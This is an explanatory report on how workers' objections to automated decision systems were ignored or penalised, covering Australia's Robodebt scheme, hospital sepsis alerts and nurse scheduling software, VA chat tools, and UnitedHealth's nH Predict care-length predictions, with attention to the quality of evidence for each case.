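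The Community and Public Sector Union, which represented these employees, took up their complaints from early 2017. It issued press releases and open letters and wrote formally to ministers and department heads, who gave little meaningful response. Melissa Donnelly, its national secretary, later quoted a Centrelink worker as saying "we all tried to tell them". Donnelly, a union leader writing after the event, is not a neutral witness, and "all" is surely an exaggeration, but Taylor's emails show that at least one employee did tell them, early and in detail.

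### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

In early 2017, Human Services defended the scheme by saying that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80 per cent could include debts the department calculated from an average after someone failed to reply.

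On 6 January the department's acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging. Human Services had never obtained any on Robodebt's use of it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop work on the request because she was worried the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, had just begun an inquiry.

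Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. Social Services then asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers behind that advice, for a new opinion. She wrote that averaging could justify a debt as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this was legally wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis, Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. On 1 March it sent both opinions and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted its process in response to the earlier concerns.

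The Ombudsman's office therefore had the original warning before it finished its report. It still concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, relying heavily on a letter of assurance from Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services. Pratt had not seen the 2014 advice and had not checked. Both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

Recipients could also challenge their debts individually at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside several averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average was not enough evidence of what someone had earned. Human Services did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, later accepted that this amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. By 18 May a summary of the case had reached the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, but neither she nor Bundy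 acted on what it meant for other people's debts. The tribunal could cancel only the debt it was reviewing, and the scheme continued to raise others. The Robodebt Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level welfare decisions.

Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell as secretary in September 2017, did ask whether the scheme was lawful. In March 2018, after a critical ruling by Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, she emailed Musolino to ask, "Did we make an error?" Musolino said no. Leon says she asked again in person, more than once, and was told the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for her confidence. It also thought that if Musolino had given candid advice by then, she would have faced awkward questions about why she had not given it in 2017.

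### A draft that nobody finished

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. An article by Carney in April 2018 strengthened her doubts, and she asked to commission outside legal advice. Her managers refused. By July, a more senior official, Allyson Essex, had come to share her doubts and had approved the request.

The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft on 14 August 2018 (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, *Exhibit 1-0129*, 2022). The draft concluded that using averaged tax data to issue debt notices was unlawful. Essex testified that she told the deputy secretary, Nathan Williamson, about the conclusion. By her account in The Canberra Times, he replied that the scheme was clearly legal. Williamson denied this. The Royal Commission believed him and found Essex's evidence inconsistent and evasive.

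Lumley gave Essex a folder containing every legal opinion on Robodebt and a chronology, and on 11 December she emailed her director to ask what was happening, but no action was under way. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but never asked for a final version. The department's lawyers let the officials who had requested the advice decide what to do with it, which seems to have been normal practice. Human Services, which was issuing the debts, did not know about the draft. According to Lawyers Weekly, the Royal Commission found that disclosure in August 2018 should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, earlier than it did. The commission recommended that departments either finalise a draft opinion within three months or record why they had not.

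### The court cases and the refunds

On 4 February 2019, Madeleine Masterton of Melbourne challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated the debt five days later and eventually dropped it. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) puts the amount at A$40,000. Because there was no longer a debt to dispute, the department avoided a hearing on whether averaging was legal.

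The government's solicitors warned in a draft of 27 March that Masterton had good prospects and that the department should consider asking the Solicitor-General about the whole scheme. Preparing that request took five months. Earlier in March, Leon had told the Ombudsman, who was working on a follow-up report, that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he had removed a section on legality from the report. She did not correct this after she received the solicitors' draft.

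A second recipient, Deanna Amato, went to court in June. The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September that averaged tax data could not by itself show that someone had been overpaid. Leon passed the advice to her minister, Stuart Robert, on 29 October, and Social Services received it on 7 November. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and lawyers for recipients began a class action the same day. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

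The government gave up the practice five years after the first legal objection, because it was about to lose in court. Its own staff had given it much of the same legal argument in 2014. The department could not end the litigation the way it could set aside an internal memo, because even after it dropped Masterton's debt, someone else could sue.

In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, though Shorten put the number of victims at 433,000. The government also settled the class action in 2020, for A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation according to The New Daily (2024).

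The scheme also lost about A$565 million. Ministers had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme. It discussed a third death and was confident there had been others.

### Findings against officials

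The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Wilson, her colleague Catherine Halbert and another official had misled the Ombudsman. It said Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared between the February briefing and the March proposal. It could not conclude that Ryman had intended to mislead anyone. Several witnesses could not recall important decisions or denied knowledge that the documents suggested they had.

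In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission named people for other bodies to investigate. Sixteen public servants went before the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees conduct in the federal bureaucracy. Its *Executive summary* blames a "relatively small number" of them for a series of poor decisions and for lacking the courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions. That description fits the senior officials better than Taylor or Lumley, who had challenged the assumptions without success.

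The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It began an investigation in April 2025, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, and reported in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Their department had told Withnell that the plan was unlawful.

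The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Campbell, Musolino, Halbert and Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not re-examine the Royal Commission's wider criticism of how they had handled the warnings. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its own investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court.

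## Hospital nurses, sepsis alerts and scheduling software

A nurse cannot check a sepsis alert the way Colleen Taylor could check a Robodebt debt against payslips, because the alert comes from software that learned its rule from thousands of past patients. The nurse can still examine the patient, as Adam Hart did in Nevada.

### How an alert reaches the bedside

Early sepsis looks like many milder illnesses, and delay makes it harder to treat. Hospitals therefore run prediction models on data in the patient's electronic record, such as heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and age. The model turns these into a risk score and updates it as new data arrive. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on the staff's screens. Staff then follow a hospital protocol, which may require them only to examine the patient or to start antibiotics or fluids.

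The alert is only an estimate of risk, but in Hart's case the protocol made it an order. Scientific American concluded that nobody involved had acted in bad faith. The hospital said that AI supported its staff's judgement and did not replace it.

Raising the threshold for a sepsis alert sends nurses to fewer patients who don't have sepsis, but the alert also misses more patients who do.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

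In the best-known test of such a model, in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan evaluated the sepsis model built into the software of Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals across the United States. They ran an external validation, which tests a model on patients it did not learn from, without relying on the company that made it. About 7 per cent of the admissions they studied involved sepsis. The model flagged 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83 per cent of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity).

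A nurse cannot tell from either figure how likely a particular alert is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of a system's alerts that turn out to be right, and it also depends on how common sepsis is. The calculation is easiest with 1,000 admissions.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
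| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the 70 patients with sepsis, the model flags 33 per cent, or 23. Of the 930 without it, the model wrongly flags 17 per cent, or 158. So 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of just under 13 per cent, and about seven in eight are false. The researchers, who had the unrounded counts, reported a value of 12 per cent.

An alert raised the chance that a patient had sepsis from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent. Without an alert, the chance was still a little under 6 per cent, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis never set off an alert.

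Most alerts are false because most patients don't have sepsis. On a ward where 30 per cent of patients had it, about 45 per cent of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. With sepsis at 7 per cent, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 17 per cent of patients without sepsis to about 3 per cent to match that.

An alert with a low predictive value can still be useful. If staff need only a minute to look at each flagged patient, eight looks for one case of sepsis may be worthwhile. The burden grows when the protocol demands more, and for Hart's patient the danger lay in the treatment that followed the alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. That is a far lower share than in Michigan, but hospital policy requires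 bedside staff to assess every alert, and he told Scientific American that this takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

An average can also hide differences between patients. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) warns that sepsis models trained on skewed historical data may underestimate the risk to non-white patients, who then set off fewer alerts and wait longer for care. A nurse is unlikely to notice this during one shift, because nothing appears on the screen when the model misses a patient.

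Epic has since released a second version, which it claims performs better. It also says that studies in clinical settings found its sepsis model improved outcomes. Scientific American reports both claims without figures, and says that later evaluations found the original model substantially less accurate than its marketing suggested. The 12 per cent figure describes the original model in one health system, so a nurse elsewhere cannot use it to judge how far to trust the current one. Ziad Obermeyer, the Berkeley professor, points out that hospitals often have to find that out for themselves, because no single authority approves medical AI the way regulators approve drugs.

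### The cost of overriding

Hospitals usually describe these systems as advisory, which implies that nurses and doctors may disregard them. But Advisory Board (2024) reported a union survey in which 40 per cent of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Nurses may still be able to disregard a score they cannot edit, but it stays on the screen for the next shift and for managers, with nothing to show that a nurse who examined the patient disagreed.

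Disagreeing with AI can also take time and attract scrutiny. In August 2026 the market-research firm Black Book Research polled 202 nurses, and TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reported the results. Only 38 per cent felt safe overriding AI. More than half said they had to write extra documentation explaining exceptions, and 58 per cent spent more time justifying decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. About half used workarounds to reduce the number of alerts. A third were less willing to report near misses, and such reports are one of the few ways a hospital can learn about a fault before it hurts someone.

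These percentages would have a margin of error of about seven points even if the 202 people had been a random sample, and nurses with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey recorded what nurses felt and how they said they behaved, so it cannot show how many employers punished an override.

Seven current and former Kaiser advice nurses, who assess patients over the telephone, told CalMatters that managers routinely criticised calls longer than 15 minutes (*Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*, 2026). Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a union steward, had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found that they had done everything right except stay under the limit. She had not seen anyone dismissed for it. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess performance. In July 2026, California's legislature was considering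 a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated care recommendations.

Overriding software also takes skill, which may fade. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026) followed cancer specialists for a year as they used software that drafts radiation treatment plans. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but after a few months one experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study covered 42 people, eight of them administrators, and relied heavily on self-reports, so it is better evidence that staff worry about losing skill than that they have lost it. If the worry is justified, a hospital cannot assume that staff who could catch errors when the software arrived will always be able to.

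### How hospitals record a fault

American hospitals collect reports of errors and near misses from their staff. Joyce and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators to explain why these reports often miss AI faults. Staff may not know that a tool uses AI, or that an update has changed how it behaves. They may blame a colleague or the patient's condition instead. Patients, who often notice other kinds of error first, usually cannot see the software.

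Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report, so staff do not need to fill out a separate form. When someone ticks the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the two people accountable for the tool, one clinical and one technical. The reviewer records how serious the event was, what caused it and what the hospital will do, even if nobody was harmed. Duke keeps complaints that are not safety events, such as an alert that disrupts a ward's work, in a separate repository. Leaders can follow both safety events and complaints on dashboards.

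Under this arrangement, Hart could have taken the objection beyond the charge nurse. The hospital could also count such objections and see when nurses on different wards had the same doubt. However, Economou works for the Duke programme that the paper describes, and the paper does not report how many flagged events led Duke to change or withdraw a tool.

American hospitals' duty to report certain device-related deaths and injuries is narrower than that, because it covers only products that legally count as medical devices. Joyce and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, has no authority over many documentation and administrative tools. Software that schedules nurses is administrative, even though the number and experience of the nurses on a shift affect patients.

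### Timpani at HCA Healthcare

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, introduced its scheduling software, Timpani, in 2023. It built the system with Palantir, a data analytics company known for its work with American defence and intelligence agencies. HCA says Palantir supplied a software platform and engineers, while HCA's clinical and nursing leaders led the design. HCA is therefore both a developer and the deployer of the system.

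Timpani generates a schedule from each nurse's skills and preferences and a forecast of patient numbers. According to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review, HCA Healthcare said at a Palantir event in 2023 that a manager then reviewed the schedule, and that managers' scheduling work had fallen from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. HCA says on its website that nursing leaders use the time saved to support their staff.

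In 2026, Wired reported that many of the HCA nurses it interviewed saw Timpani, the company's scheduling software, as a danger to patients. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises Wired's article, reports that about 130 of HCA's 190 locations use the system. The nurses said it often scheduled too few people, or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, recalled recent shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior. She said she had delayed care for the sickest patients while she guided those colleagues through milder cases.

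Retzloff had also requested 50 particular shifts over four months and was given different ones more than half the time. HCA reports that its nurses get 98 per cent of their shift preferences, and that Timpani schedules them on an average of 1 per cent of the days they ask to have off. Her count and HCA's averages could both be accurate, because the system could work badly at one hospital without much effect on an average over millions of shifts. Her record alone is not enough to judge how well it works in the rest of the chain.

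The disagreement that matters most for safety is over who can correct a bad schedule. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit schedules at first, but that a central team in Nashville now handles problems and reviews appeals without speaking to the people who make them. HCA says nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients' needs require it. Both accounts may be true if only people senior to the managers nurses deal with have this power, or if they seldom use it. HCA could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing how often hospitals changed Timpani's schedules and who made the changes.

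Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it dismissed her in retaliation for raising concerns about Timpani. She also alleges that HCA routinely deleted data that Timpani used to build schedules, which made it impossible to audit how well the system worked. By early October, when Wired published its article, HCA had not responded in court, and no court had tested her claims. If she is right about the data, HCA may be unable to show whether its nurses are mistaken.

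HCA denies that it designed Timpani to cut staffing at patients' expense, and says it keeps improving the system in response to nurses' feedback. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in a July 2026 paper that Timpani had reduced the use of expensive contract nurses and improved retention, and that more than 98 per cent of schedules included a mix of skills and experience. But a schedule can include that mix and still have too few nurses, and both the figures and the definition of "mix" are HCA's own.

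### The AI Now report on nursing

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) also examines Timpani in detail, along with two other systems. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry, opens with a nurse called Susan arriving for a shift she had asked not to work. She has spent the week looking for someone who could override the scheduling software. Susan is a fictional composite based on several nurses' accounts, so her story illustrates their complaints but is not further evidence for them.

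The evidence comes from eight focus groups that Wells and Park held between April and June 2026 with 16 registered nurses in six states, and from a workshop in September with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are, or whether they differ between public, non-profit and commercial hospitals. HCA argued that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the effect of its software.

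HCA is right about frequency, since a sample chosen from one campaigning union cannot show what share of 100,000 nurses have a problem with Timpani. Small samples are more useful for learning how a system works in a particular place. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, identified by the pseudonym Luke, said that nobody at his workplace could change the published schedules and that staff could reach the Nashville team only through the app. If that is accurate, HCA's general assurance about local control does not hold for at least one hospital. Retzloff and another nurse in Wired's article are leaders of the same union, so their similar accounts are not fully independent.

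Other participants described tools that had replaced people. Alex, a nurse in Nevada, said his hospital used to have staff sit beside patients at risk of falling. It now relied on a remote worker who watched patients in five facilities, and Alex did not know how many patients that person was watching at once. A nurse who thinks the worker is watching too many patients would need that number to make a convincing complaint.

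The nurses have also taken their complaints outside the chain of command. A union of about 500 nurses at a Missouri psychiatric centre filed a grievance under its contract, arguing that HCA did not sufficiently honour scheduling preferences, and the case was heading for arbitration. National Nurses United says that HCA refused its requests for information about the software. In December 2026, nurses from HCA hospitals protested outside Palantir's office in Tampa, Florida. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reported a union survey of 256 Timpani users, which indicated that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir did not comment on the protest but had earlier called the union's claims baseless. According to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), the union was starting contract talks at 18 HCA facilities. The talks gave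 the union a reason to publicise the complaints then, but have no bearing on whether they are true.

### When alerts help and hospitals listen

Some warning systems have improved care. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, led research on a sepsis alert that asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss each warning. Her group reported in 2022 that patients were less likely to die when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomised, so better staffing on some wards may explain part of the difference. Saria also founded a company that sells the system. She told Scientific American that clinicians will not use a tool that disrupts their work or that they can't understand.

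CONCERN, an early-warning system that Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University helped to invent, draws on nurses' suspicions. When nurses are uneasy about a patient, they tend to check on them more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. The software looks for those patterns and warns the whole care team. In a large trial published in 2025, patients on hospital units that used CONCERN had a lower risk of death and shorter stays than patients on units that did not. Rossetti (2026) discloses that she is a named inventor on a related patent application. The system does not help nurses who object to the software itself, but it does alert doctors to unease that a nurse might never put into words.

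Other hospitals have responded to complaints by changing the software. At the University of California, San Francisco, nurses in the infusion centres, where patients receive drugs such as chemotherapy through a drip, told their director that some had heavier workloads than others. The hospital began using a tool that suggests a nurse for each patient, and the nurse in charge can accept or reject each suggestion, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*. The director, Marisa Quinn, credits the tool with lower burnout, but she runs the service, so her assessment is not independent.

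The cancer specialists whom Ehsan and colleagues studied were uneasy about accepting plans they couldn't explain, so the researchers added a panel showing which colleagues had changed a plan, when and why. Only clinicians could see these records, and the hospital kept them out of performance reviews. In the Black Book survey, by contrast, half the nurses said their employers used data from AI systems for performance reviews or coaching. People are more likely to record disagreements honestly if they don't expect a manager to use the records against them.

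Consulting nurses before a purchase may prevent some of these disputes. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, admits he first staffed his team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound care nurse proposed a tool to predict bedsores. The hospital built it, and she now trains her colleagues to use it.

### The inspector general's memorandum on chat tools

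The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for veterans. Its nurses and doctors can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot, with patient information. They use the tools to help write clinical notes and support medical decisions, and sometimes copy the output straight into a patient's record. A chat tool can invent a symptom or leave out an allergy, and the resulting note may read as smoothly as an accurate one.

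The VA Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, began reviewing the VA health system's use of generative AI in October 2025. In January 2026, before finishing the review, it sent the head of the health system a memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning of a potential risk to patients. The VA had introduced the tools without consulting its own National Center for Patient Safety, and it had no formal process for reporting, tracking or responding to safety risks from them. Without such a process, according to the memorandum as quoted by MeriTalk, the VA had no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns of error. Cheryl Mason, the inspector general, told WMAR-2 News in *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that each professional was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a fault.

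A clinician who spotted an invented detail could correct the note, but nobody was collecting these corrections to see whether the tool kept making the same mistake. The VA's Maryland health system told WMAR-2 that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions. This does not address the memorandum's concern about what happens after staff find an error.

The memorandum made no recommendations. The VA Office of Inspector General made them on 11 June in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the VA's AI leaders had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and had compared the tools to a search engine. The inspector general called that comparison flawed, because a search engine finds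 existing text while a chat tool composes new text. The VA also had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not check them if a fault emerged.

The VA already handled another product better. Its trial of software that listens to appointments and drafts notes gave users a way to report problems and the VA a way to look for patterns. The inspector general recommended safeguards for the chat tools, and asked the VA to treat them as high-impact and monitor their risks through its existing patient safety programmes. The VA agreed and supplied action plans, but this does not show that clinicians' reports now reach anyone who can act on them. An inspector general can review a whole health system and warn its leaders, but it cannot run their reporting system.

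### Union contracts and the Montefiore layoffs

At UC Davis Health, a union contract let nurse Melissa Beebe request a formal discussion with management before the hospital introduced the BioButton monitor, though it did not let her stop the pilot. She asked how the monitor would work on different body types and how quickly nurses had to respond to its alerts, and says managers had few clear answers. They told nurses it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, a particular risk on her ward. Beebe objected that the signs it measured, such as heart rate and temperature, change late in such a stroke, while confusion or slurred speech can come earlier.

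Nurses in New York City sought stronger terms. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association testified before the City Council. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, said nurses still had to check the work of an AI agent that calls heart patients before procedures. In January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike, mainly over staffing and workplace protections. The strike lasted 41 days and ended in a three-year contract that included safeguards against AI, according to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*.

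A dispute over those safeguards soon followed at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. It involved 12 utilization review nurses, who study patients' records and show insurers that treatment was medically necessary. When they returned from the strike in February, Montefiore had them use software from the company Datavant to send information to insurers. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* reports that Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at the hospital for almost 40 years, thought the software was meant to clear the backlog from the strike. But the nurses had to keep using it after the workload returned to normal. In May a union representative told them the hospital planned to eliminate their jobs, and in early July it laid off all 12.

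The union says that Montefiore replaced the nurses with AI and broke the new contract. The hospital calls these claims inaccurate and misleading, and describes Datavant's product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. A spokesperson did not address whether the program uses AI, although Datavant calls its product an AI platform on its website. The order of events fits the union's account, but it would also fit a decision to cut the department for other reasons.

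Shuler was also concerned about patients, because her work could involve complicated discussions about medication changes and discharge plans, which she thought software would handle badly. This makes Montefiore's word "nonclinical" important. Thubron does not quote the contract's AI safeguards, but if they protect only clinical judgement, they may not cover software that deals with insurers, even when experienced nurses used to do the work.

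## UnitedHealth's predictions of care length and the case managers who had to follow them

Utilization review nurses such as Marilyn Shuler argue a hospital's case to insurers, and many of the people they argue with are also nurses or therapists. At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, nurses and therapists worked as case managers for older patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. They followed each patient's progress and advised the company on how long to keep paying.

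The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. For decades some nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary because each extra day brought in money, so insurers have a reason to check, but they also save money whenever a stay ends early. By 2023 naviHealth was managing this care for more than 15 million people, in UnitedHealth's own plans and those of competitors such as Humana.

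### From a prediction to a cut-off date

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of about six million past patients and produces a report with the expected hours of therapy, the length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and trouble swallowing, it estimated 17 days.

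Past stays don't always reflect medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, the Berkeley professor, pointed out that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, so software trained on their stays will reflect those limits. A prediction based on an average will also be too short for many patients who are sicker than average. NaviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of its predictions' accuracy.

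Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous, to show how predicted lengths of care were used in payment decisions. NaviHealth instructed case managers to discuss the likely discharge date on their first visit and to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted day. The case manager then recommended either more care or an end to payment, and one of the company's physicians made the final decision.

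In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth physician cited the estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified. Two days later, on the 17th day, her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying, although she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. In 2020 the software predicted that Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealth member, would need 15 days, although her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off a broken leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealth stopped paying within days of the predicted date, and a judge ordered it to pay for her whole stay.

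UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that staff used nH Predict to suggest services and help families plan the next step, while medical directors made every coverage decision under Medicare's criteria (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). That is compatible with much of what the former employees described, because a physician may sign every refusal even though the prediction determines when coverage comes into question and which stays look too long. The federal agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay but cannot end care based on the prediction alone. Whether naviHealth's physicians respected that limit depends on how often they departed from the predicted date, which the company has not published.

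### The 1 per cent target

In 2021 case managers in at least two states complained internally that physicians were ending payment for patients the case managers had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told staff to keep documenting their cases. A senior clinical manager later told STAT that the company had been unaware of the complaints.

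Former employees said that managers questioned staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays and suggested that they needed retraining. For 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the length nH Predict projected. In 2023 it reduced the margin to less than 1 per cent.

The company calculated the margin across all of a case manager's patients. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients. If each was predicted to stay 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the margin less than five days. One extra week of antibiotics for one patient would exceed it, unless another patient left early. The 2023 figure included short stays, so a patient who deteriorated and went back to hospital in the first week would have made the case manager's result look better.

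Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, said naviHealth dismissed her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for missing paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. She recalled a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs at home when his predicted discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Two other former case managers, speaking anonymously, also said that extending stays put their targets at risk.

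NaviHealth told STAT that the target relied on company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. But one of the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals for 2023. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, though they don't show how many people naviHealth disciplined for missing it. The former employees who spoke to STAT may also have been unhappier than most.

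### What the target concealed

Like the Robodebt staff, the case managers had to apply a calculation that they doubted, but naviHealth also scored them on how closely patients' actual stays matched it. A case manager who asks for more days is telling the company about something the software may have missed, such as stairs in the patient's home or a new infection. With enough of these requests, the company could see which kinds of patient tend to need more care than nH Predict estimates. A nurse's override of a sepsis alert is useful to a hospital for the same reason. If asking for more time counts against case managers, some will stop asking, and the company can no longer tell whether a lack of requests means that patients are well or that staff are worried about their jobs.

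The target also made it harder to check whether the predictions were accurate. When payment stops on the predicted day, many patients leave on or near that day because they cannot afford to stay. Predicted and actual stays then match closely in the records, whether or not the patients were ready to go home. If naviHealth adds those stays to its database, the software will learn from payment cut-offs it helped cause. The company has said little about what the database contains.

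Insurers have a reasonable case for monitoring how far stays exceed a forecast, since a case manager who approves every extension does not protect the insurer against nursing homes that keep patients for the money. An insurer could do this without penalising staff for justified extensions, for instance by having an independent clinician review a sample of extensions and by tracking how many patients return to hospital soon after discharge.

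Appeals could have provided some of the missing information, because outside contractors decide whether a patient still qualifies when payment is ending. But supervisors at naviHealth treated appeals as a problem with the case manager's work. Lynch said her supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high." Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could begin another review. The company said repeat refusals had legitimate causes, such as a family finishing a wheelchair ramp, and that it sometimes disagreed with the contractor.

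### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the day STAT reported the 1 per cent target. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal.

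The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) decided which claims could go ahead. Medicare patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Judge John Tunheim excused them, partly because of their untested allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that nobody could finish it.

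He then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. Claims such as insurance bad faith would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions were reasonable, which federal rules already govern. The two surviving claims were for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under a contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about care. The court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on whether nH Predict is accurate, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not necessarily show that the predictions were wrong.

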